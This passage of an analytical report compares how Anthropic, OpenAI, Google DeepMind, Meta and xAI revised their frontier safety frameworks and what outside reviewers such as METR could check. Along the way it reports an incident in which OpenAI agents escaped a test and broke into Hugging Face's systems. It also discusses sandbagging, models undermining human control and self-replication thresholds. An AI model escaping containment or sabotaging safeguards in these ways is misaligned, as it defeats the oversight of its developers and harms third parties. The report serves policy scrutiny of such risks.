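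The board and the LTBT also lost some advance notice. Under Version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy a model with both bodies "before moving forward". Under Version 3.4, they only have to share it promptly after approving a Risk Report.

### What Anthropic put in its place

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the main replacement for the old duty. It lists dated goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. Unlike an amendment to the policy, a change to the Roadmap does not expressly require the board's approval.

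Anthropic has met some of these goals. It launched its security research projects and, by April 2026, had completed an internal review of how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. A harder goal was to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. When Anthropic set this goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it by 1 January 2027.

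Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September. This is good evidence that a public goal can lead to useful work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose a goal it had a plan for reaching, and it ran the comparison and graded the result itself. The old duty would have mattered most for safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build.

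### Was the old promise unconditional?

Critics of version 3.0 often describe the earlier commitment to pause as unconditional, and the text of version 1.0 gives them a lot of support. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

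The promise applied only after a warning from tests that Anthropic ran. The company then had to pause training and analyse the risk. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy with the board's approval and resume training. Anthropic also had its narrow exception for an "extreme emergency".

The promise's wording was even weaker by the time Anthropic dropped it, because version 2.2 contained the wider exception for dangerous competitors. Anthropic overlooks this exception in version 3.0, where it describes the previous policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

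Calling the commitment "unconditional" is therefore nearly right for version 1.0, as far as competitors are concerned, but wrong for version 2.2. The word still conveys how much Anthropic gave up in version 3.0. Both earlier versions required the company to stop if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, unless it could point to a specific exception. Under version 3.0, it can continue without an exception.

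The amendment clause had always reserved Anthropic's right to change the policy, so the company could legally and practically withdraw its promise to pause at any time. But a reader of version 1.0 would have expected changes to the tests and safety levels, and nothing in the text suggested that the duty to pause was provisional.

### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic argues that the first two versions partly succeeded. The requirement to have safeguards ready before a launch led the company to develop its filters for biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds did not persuade governments to act, partly because test results were ambiguous and partly because politicians had turned their attention to competition and economic growth.

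The higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, posed a different problem. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that had promised such security would have to stop, perhaps for years, once its models became dangerous enough to require it. Anthropic says it could have avoided this by writing standards that were easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead, it acknowledged before the commitment came due that it could not meet it.

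Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its own policy. He maintains that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He hoped the policies would make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators practices to copy and build agreement about the risks. METR also suggested in its original proposal that companies include an escape clause in case less careful rivals pressed ahead.

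Karnofsky thinks a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as protection against jailbreaks was. That protection required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, which would require security against states. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security by then without a pause or something close to one, and he did not think it would be a good idea for Anthropic to pause alone.

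Karnofsky also believes the old policy damaged the company's judgment about risk. If a company must stop when it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to find that the model has not. In November 2026, Anthropic found that it had met its AI research threshold. This gives the argument some support, since the evidence was borderline and the company might have hesitated if the finding had obliged it to halt.

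### The case against

Karnofsky's critics replied that they valued the policy mainly because it might stop a company against its wishes. They argued that a commitment Anthropic can remove when it becomes inconvenient is only a description of its current plans. Some remembered Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company. Others said that people had chosen jobs partly because they believed the company would pause. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change greatly, and that he had seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise.

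His answer is reasonable as an account of his own expectations, but few readers of version 1.0 would have shared them. The critics' argument is also too strong in one respect, because even a promise that a company can withdraw has some force. To withdraw it, the company needs its board's approval, has to explain the decision publicly and suffers some embarrassment. Anthropic's work on filters shows that the old policy affected what the company did.

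Another objection is that dropping Anthropic's old promise makes it easier for other companies to treat a lack of proof that their models are safe enough as normal. While the promise stood, at least one leading company accepted that it had to provide such proof. Anthropic also recommends standards that it does not promise to follow, which makes its advice easier to dismiss. Some critics disputed the claim that governments had failed to act, pointing out that the European Union's code of practice already tells companies to proceed only if they determine that the remaining risk is acceptable.

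The decision continued to damage Anthropic's reputation. When the Center for AI Safety organised a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic unsafe, it cited the dropped commitment among its reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company as a whole more favourably, writing that it could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thought its safety culture was relatively strong but still inadequate.

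GovAI's verdict on version 3.0 was mixed, which is fair because the rewrite improved reporting but removed the policy's strongest restriction. Anthropic argues convincingly that it could not meet the highest security standards alone. That argument supports changing the safeguards required at those levels, or making a narrower promise to pause for a limited time. It does not show that the company needed to remove the general duty to stop, particularly since version 2.2 already had an exception for dangerous competitors.

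Anthropic's delays in November 2026 show that it can still slow down without a rule requiring it to. In the essay announcing them, Amodei wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble. Since February, Anthropic's policy has relied almost entirely on the company's willingness to do so.

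### Version 3.3 and novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for models that could help create new chemical or biological weapons, changing both how much a model must be able to do and how destructive the weapon must be. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

| | Version 3.0 | Wording introduced in version 3.3 | Effect on the threshold |
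|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for scarce human experts | Harder to meet |
| How much of the work | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from designing a new agent to spreading it | Probably harder to meet |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Probably easier to meet, since a stronger team needs less help |
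| How destructive the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | Easier to meet |
| Point of comparison | Not given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |

Under the new wording, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic did not change the safeguards it plans for such a model. It will still extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of requests and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

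Neither version is stricter in every case, as two hypothetical models show. The first lets a team design a weapon far worse than COVID-19 in two years instead of six, but the team still has to recruit a leading specialist. This model crosses the old threshold because its help is significant, but it does not cross the new one because it cannot replace the specialist. The second model can completely replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, so it crosses the new threshold but not the old one.

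A model that can help an expert will probably come sooner than one that can replace an expert, because helping is usually easier. The new wording is therefore more likely to delay a finding that a model has crossed the threshold, so it loosens the policy overall. Lowering the required level of destruction was still an improvement, since a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would be a catastrophe.

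The fixed comparison with 2023 is also useful, because Anthropic cannot dismiss a model as only slightly better than its predecessor. But the new definition still leaves the company to judge when a model "functionally" substitutes for an expert. For example, experts could disagree about whether a model has replaced a specialist if it can answer every question the specialist could but fails to notice a mistake that would ruin an experiment.

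Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the policy changes since the previous report in February. A model could fall below the threshold in August with abilities that would have crossed it in February, so any comparison of the two reports needs to account for the change.

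## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have rewritten theirs

OpenAI has rewritten its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025. It improved how it checks safeguards, but it dropped several fixed rules and stopped tracking some dangers. In August 2026 it announced that it would change the framework again. Google DeepMind has revised its framework three times since May 2024. It mostly added dangers and protections to the framework, though it can depart from many of the protections when it judges others adequate.

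| Framework | Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2 (15 April 2025) | "Sufficiently minimize" replaces a fixed limit on the risk left after safeguards | Both | OpenAI tests safeguards better, but against no described level of risk |
| OpenAI 2 | Safeguards Reports | Tightening | Staff must set out evidence for each safeguard |
| OpenAI 2 | Low and Medium ratings dropped | Loosening | OpenAI no longer reports progress below High |
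| OpenAI 2 | Persuasion removed | Loosening | No model can be too persuasive to release |
| OpenAI 2 | Self-copying, nuclear and radiological abilities become research topics | Loosening | They no longer trigger safeguards automatically |
| OpenAI 2 | Deliberate underperformance and sabotage of safeguards become research topics | Tightening | OpenAI commits to studying two more dangers |
| OpenAI 2 | Critical cyber threshold covers "many" well-protected systems, not all software | Tightening | A model can reach it sooner |
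| OpenAI 2 | Independent audits become conditional | Loosening | OpenAI decides whether outsiders test a model |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (4 February 2025) | A recommended security level for each threshold | Tightening | Version 1.0 had not matched security to thresholds |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 (22 September 2025) | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Tightening | The framework covers another danger |
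| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Narrower definition of the weapons threshold | Probably loosening | A model must add harm "at severe scale" |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Tracked Capability Levels | Tightening | Some duties begin at a lower level of danger |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Higher recommended security against misuse | Tightening | It covers insiders and well-funded criminals |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Misalignment merged with AI research | Both | Misalignment gets a firm procedure, but the strictest steps depend on research ability |
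| Meta (April 2026) | New framework adds loss of control | Tightening | The old one covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |

### OpenAI's old and new release rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without safeguards. The score with safeguards, called the post-mitigation score, determined whether OpenAI could release the model.

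OpenAI's December 2023 rule allowed it to release only models "with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". In April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a rule that a model reaching High "must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release.

OpenAI's old method of repeating a capability test after training a model to refuse could give false reassurance. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about making a dangerous virus, but only 5% after refusal training. The second test would show a large fall in risk, yet an attacker with a working jailbreak might still get the model to answer 80% of the questions. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in its 2025 change log. Under Safeguards Reports, OpenAI needs stronger evidence because the reports cover each safeguard separately.

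The old rule at least described its limit. In cybersecurity, a Medium model might let attackers do key tasks in less than half the time, while a High model could develop valuable attacks on well-protected targets without human help. Outsiders could argue about which description fitted a safeguarded model, but the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", comes with no similar description. The old limit was not entirely firm, though, since OpenAI wrote elsewhere in the document that it was "aiming to keep" the remaining risk at Medium or below.

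The old rule may not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra in September 2026. The version with ordinary access rarely completed requests to build a demonstration attack, so OpenAI could plausibly have rated it Medium or lower. The version for approved defenders usually completed them, which suggests a higher rating. But the 2023 text allowed OpenAI to count restricting a model to trusted parties as a safeguard, so the company might have released both versions. It would still have had to assign a level to the remaining risk.

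OpenAI also changed when it must stop development. Under the 2023 rule, it could not continue if it forecast that a model would reach Critical, unless its safeguards would by then bring the risk back to High. In one of the rule's worked examples, a model was forecast to become Critical for cybersecurity within six months, and OpenAI stopped training it until safeguards were ready. Under the 2025 version, a forecast still calls for extra safeguards during development, but the instruction to halt appears only beside the Critical threshold itself. This looser rule gave OpenAI more freedom to continue development in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical but had not yet found that it was.

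OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium ratings because they had not been "operationally involved" in its work. This may have been true in practice, although it is an odd description of Medium, which was the highest level of remaining risk the old rule allowed at release. OpenAI wrote in the same document that none of its models so far had been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, so the Medium limit had probably never held back a model.

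### The dangers OpenAI stopped tracking

In 2023 OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. Since 2025 it has tracked cybersecurity, biological and chemical capability, and AI self-improvement. It tracks a danger only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

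Persuasion had been prominent in OpenAI's first framework. A model would reach High if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which OpenAI thought could dramatically affect elections. At Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In OpenAI's other worked example, the company held back a model rated High for persuasion until safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and improved the model's security so that foreign disinformation groups could not steal it.

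OpenAI removed the persuasion category because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, along with a ban on using its products for political campaigning and investigations into misuse. These measures can stop a propagandist from using a model, but they do not set a level at which a model would be too persuasive to release.

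The definition of severe harm also largely excludes persuasion. If a model swung a national election without causing deaths or measurable financial loss, the framework would not count the result as severe. OpenAI's view that society must deal with persuasion is reasonable, but society must also deal with cyberattacks, which OpenAI still tracks. In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its separate compliance document for California and the European Union.

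Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises OpenAI's framework more broadly for applying only to specific, named and measurable threats. If nobody can build a good test for a danger, OpenAI has no threshold for it, however severe. The 2023 version of the framework had partly addressed this gap with a continuing search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks the company had not yet identified.

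OpenAI partly addressed this by creating research categories for dangers that did not meet all five criteria. It promised to study these dangers and develop tests for them, but the framework gives only a "potential response" to each. With two of the categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, OpenAI gave more attention to models that work against their developers. Others came from the old list of tracked dangers. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from that list to the research categories mainly because much of the necessary information is classified and it could not study the risk fully, although its own analysis suggested that nuclear risks were likely to be substantially more severe.

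A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own also became a research category. Under the 2023 framework, a model was Critical if it could do this profitably with little human instruction, or if it could copy its own weights out of OpenAI's systems. Either ability could have required the company to stop development. Since 2025, the listed response to autonomous replication has been to make it a tracked category, which would then need its own thresholds.

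Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold in October 2024, and Google DeepMind dropped a similar one in February 2025. Within six months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as a trigger for safeguards on its own. That left their frameworks less suited to the incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents did not copy their own weights, so the old threshold might not have applied, but they acted independently in the way it was designed to address.

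Some of OpenAI's edits to individual thresholds were just as important, and one made it easier to find a model Critical for cybersecurity. In 2023, a model met that threshold if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, a standard that no company could realistically test. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts had tested Astra against one browser and one operating system, so they could not have reached a finding of Critical this way under the old wording. A model can also be Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack, and OpenAI left that route unchanged.

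OpenAI loosened its biological threshold. In 2023, it classed a model as Critical if it enabled anyone at all to make a known biological weapon. It has since removed that test, so such a model would now be High unless it met another part of the Critical definition. The company would need safeguards before releasing it but would not have to halt its development.

### What OpenAI's change log left out

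OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with version 2, including the removal of persuasion and the decision to "deprioritize" safety drills, which the first framework had called for at least once a year. The drills were meant to rehearse the company's response to a sudden emergency, including how it would cope with commercial pressure. OpenAI said it would focus instead on continuous red-teaming, which tests a model and its safeguards but not the people who have to decide whether to stop.

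Several other loosened commitments are missing from OpenAI's change log or hard to recognise in it. The log does not mention, for example, the change to outside audits. In 2023, OpenAI promised that independent third parties would audit its test results and safeguards. It now promises outside testing only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and when such testing is "available and feasible".

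OpenAI also used to promise new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Under version 2, it tests models before release and tests them earlier only if it forecasts a severe risk during development. OpenAI pointed out that reasoning models could gain new abilities without as much training, which made compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. That is a good reason to add another trigger, but not to remove the compute trigger. However, version 2 expressly covers powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

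The change log describes another edit as giving "more detail" about how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities. The 2023 version said that OpenAI would test copies of a model specially trained for each kind of misuse. Version 2 calls for testing a copy that rarely refuses, and gives further training as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. An attacker who stole the weights could also do that training, so the new tests may understate what a stolen model could do.

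OpenAI described its changes to oversight as an effort to "clarify" its governance. Under the first version, directors received appropriate documents without having to ask, and leadership consulted them when choosing members of the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 gives directors "visibility" into the process and lets them demand reports, but omits both earlier promises.

The online review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the first version had barely discussed. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be in its safeguards. The methods did improve, but the reviewer is right that the most important standard is still undefined.

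### Whether OpenAI revised the framework again in 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework by early December 2026. Under version 2, it must review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. It could therefore have met the April 2026 deadline by reviewing the framework without changing it, and it had no duty to publish the review.

In its August announcement, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would revise the framework to cover training and release together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023. That description understates the 2025 rewrite, which changed the dangers OpenAI tracked, the ratings and the release rule.

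Before the new text came out, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning that involves tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 2 contains no comparable rule covering all such training runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the model involved in the break-in was not monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do.

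On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explained how the company uses isolated environments, alignment tests and monitoring from research to public release.

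These measures tightened OpenAI's practice but did not change its framework. Changing the framework requires a formal review and decision. The new monitoring requirement appears only in a blog post, so OpenAI could relax it without going through that process.

### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, described several levels of security but did not specify which level each dangerous ability required. Version 2.0, from February 2025, recommended a level for each, using a RAND scale on which higher levels protect model weights against more capable thieves. It also added an early approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately undermines human control.

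Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new version defined the weapons threshold more precisely but also seems to have loosened it, which probably helped Gemini 3 Pro avoid an alert.

The same version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause further harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

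The two companies drew different conclusions from similar facts. Google DeepMind acknowledges that manipulation causes harm more slowly than the other dangers and that society may be able to defend itself. It therefore argues against very expensive security but keeps the threshold. OpenAI's criteria exclude a danger whose harm is not immediate and can be remedied. Google DeepMind's approach is better suited to a risk that nobody understands well, because the company must at least keep checking for it. Its threshold is still hard to meet, since a model must be both persuasive and likely to cause severe harm.

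Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026 without a press release, although it made several important changes. The main one created Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are "significant" but not "severe". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of significant harm. Google must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before a public release, but it does not need the full safety case it would prepare at a Critical Capability Level.

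Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels tightened its framework by starting some duties earlier. But the company doesn't specify how many deaths or how much damage separates significant harm from severe harm. It also created no Tracked Capability Level for cybersecurity, where earlier duties might have been most useful because several of its models had already set off the alert for the critical level.

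The second new level concerns a model's stealth and awareness of its situation. It applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control if the company took no further precautions. Google must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from important uses inside the company. Google therefore bears the burden of proof and must follow a firm procedure on a subject that version 3.0 had treated as exploratory. It can still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies involved.

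Version 3.1 also merged the misalignment area with the one for machine-learning research and development. The two are related because a model that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it. But both critical levels in the merged area depend on how far AI accelerates or automates research. A model that was very good at hiding its actions but poor at research would reach only the lower, tracked level, so Google would not have to write a safety case for it.

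For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind raised its recommended security from level 2 to a new "level 2+". The extra measures are aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, and might include background checks and a dedicated insider-threat team. Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction eleven months earlier, when it excluded more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. Google's level is still only a recommendation. Version 3.1 of Google's framework appears to be the latest.

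### Meta and xAI

In April 2026, Meta replaced its February 2025 framework with one with a different name and structure. The new framework is stricter in scope because it adds loss of control to the dangers it covers. It may not be stricter overall, although Meta describes it as more rigorous, because a framework can cover more dangers and still require less protection against each one.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and released its Grok 4 model in July, before publishing the finished policy in August. The delay loosened xAI's commitment in practice, since the company launched a frontier model without the policy it had said would be ready. The European terms in its June 2026 version make the policy easier to compare with legal requirements but do not by themselves make its safeguards stronger.

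### How companies record changes, and when they make them

Anthropic keeps the fullest record, a public log of every version of its policy, usually with reasons for the changes. OpenAI's twelve-point list explains its main decisions but omits some of the promises the company dropped. Google DeepMind's current framework dates all four versions but lists the changes only for version 3.1, so readers have to compare the old documents to learn what version 3.0 removed. Meta changed its framework's name and structure, which makes its versions difficult to compare.

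The companies wrote all these records themselves, and they tend to describe additions more clearly than removals. OpenAI's list has a separate entry for Safeguards Reports but none for the weaker promise on audits. Such omissions matter because few readers will compare two long documents line by line, as Zhu did.

The timing of some changes has also attracted suspicion, though the evidence does not show that OpenAI rewrote its framework to release o3. OpenAI published version 2 right before it released the model, and The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. But OpenAI (2025) had announced in February that it was revising the framework and planned to publish the new version that year. It also rated o3 below High, so the model did not need the new release rule.

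Public events explain several publication dates at least as well as model releases do. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its framework days before the AI Seoul Summit and version 2.0 less than a week before the next summit, in Paris. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta and xAI produced their first texts in the same period.

Frequent releases also make it likely that an amendment will coincide with one by chance. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI named six earlier systems for which it had published safety findings, the oldest of them less than a year old. With a release about every two months, almost any amendment would fall within a few weeks of one. It is more useful to check whether an edit changed a rule that the company was about to apply. Anthropic made such an edit in May 2025, when it narrowed its security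 standard days before activating it.

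## What outsiders can see, check and enforce

The public learns how a company has applied its safety framework mainly from what that company publishes. METR has seen far more at Anthropic, but in November 2026 Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. California and the European Union can now fine companies over their handling of catastrophic risk, but no authority appears to have penalised a company for departing from its safety framework.

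### What companies promise to publish

Anthropic says it will try to minimise redactions to its public Risk Reports. The broadest reason it lists for withholding material is intellectual property, which its policy says includes "confidential business information". That could cover almost any figure about how the company trains its models, including figures that would show whether AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic aims to justify each redaction briefly but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

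OpenAI's framework also allows the company to summarise its findings. A summary can be harder to check than a redacted document, because blacked-out text shows readers where something is missing. For example, OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report on Astra, so readers could not see how much detail it had left out on any particular weakness.

Some companies publish more than they have to. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have withheld. However, the report is 186 pages long, which makes important findings easy to miss. Most press coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor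 chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filters appeared in the report's fourth section and received less attention.

### Late and missing reports

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, published a short model card about three weeks later and added fuller safety details at the end of April. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had planned to publish a model card when the model became generally available. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results during those six weeks.

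OpenAI's explanation is more convincing than Google's. OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models, so GPT-4.1 plausibly added little risk, although a short published comparison would have let readers check this. Google's explanation relied on the word "experimental", which describes a company's plans for a model and does not limit what people can do with it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

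In both cases, the company avoided or postponed a report by deciding which category its model belonged to. California has since narrowed this kind of discretion. Its law requires a report by the time a company releases a new frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a company would struggle to apply that exemption to a product that anyone can use.

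### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of any "significantly redacted" Risk Report that covers a model it has found to cross its AI research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

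The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can decide that a report meets this description. The wording suggests that any one of them is enough, so the trustees could decide this even if the RSO and the chief executive were reluctant. But all four can read the full report, so they have to imagine how the public version looks to somebody who cannot. An outside researcher would know best whether the public version is sufficient, but has no formal say. Anthropic's main answer is that at least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can raise concerns.

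Reviewers receive everything except material that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They assess the evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted material is relevant to their disagreements. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what else they publish, including criticism of its conduct.

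About once a year, Anthropic must also pay a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the RSO approved a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but would not assess whether they were right to approve it.

### METR's review of the February Risk Report

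In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests had become too easy, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

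METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic had not shown it. The lowest answer on Anthropic's employee survey was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the chance was very low. Anthropic also told employees that the survey would help it rule the next safety level in or out, and the table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR warns in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this framing may have encouraged answers that understated the model's abilities.

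Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, but it objected that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

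Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. In correspondence with METR, it disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which readers could not have learned from the public report. The correct result was therefore that 15 employees thought the chance was below 50% and one had not directly answered. METR called this a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence.

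METR based its agreement with Anthropic on evidence beyond the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the Risk Report alone.

METR prepared an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the miscount. The update dropped one significant criticism and one minor one but kept METR's other main objections. METR also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in the efficiency of algorithms. Anthropic cited leading indicators in its August report, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

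The review was useful but slow. METR started it on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the review did not cover.

### How much METR could see and publish

METR's access to Anthropic has grown since its pilot review in October 2025, when METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a sabotage risk report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) again received an unredacted report for its next sabotage review. The October 2026 review was narrower. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

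| METR's work on Anthropic | What METR saw | What Anthropic withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage report | Drafts with and without redactions, and further private evidence | Parts of its own report, which METR thought justified on balance |
| March 2026: sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The full report, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of its own report |
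| May 2026: automated research | Survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | Nothing from METR's review, though it could have redacted or vetoed it |
| 20 October 2026: misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Nothing from METR's review, though it could have redacted or vetoed it |
| 5 November 2026: pace of AI research | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

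Anthropic's power to veto a review matters even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to avoid provoking a veto. METR accepted this power in its early reviews as part of a pilot, but said that in future it wanted to limit Anthropic to redacting sensitive information.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for the November assessment and conducted about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

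Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them.

More access led to more redaction, because METR had seen more that Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The October review was published without redactions, but it was based on one document that Anthropic had written. An outsider probably learned more from the heavily redacted November assessment, so counting redactions alone is a poor way to judge how open a company is.

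Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly about safety, since publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the race that worries Anthropic, but the redactions also protect the company's lead over its rivals. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

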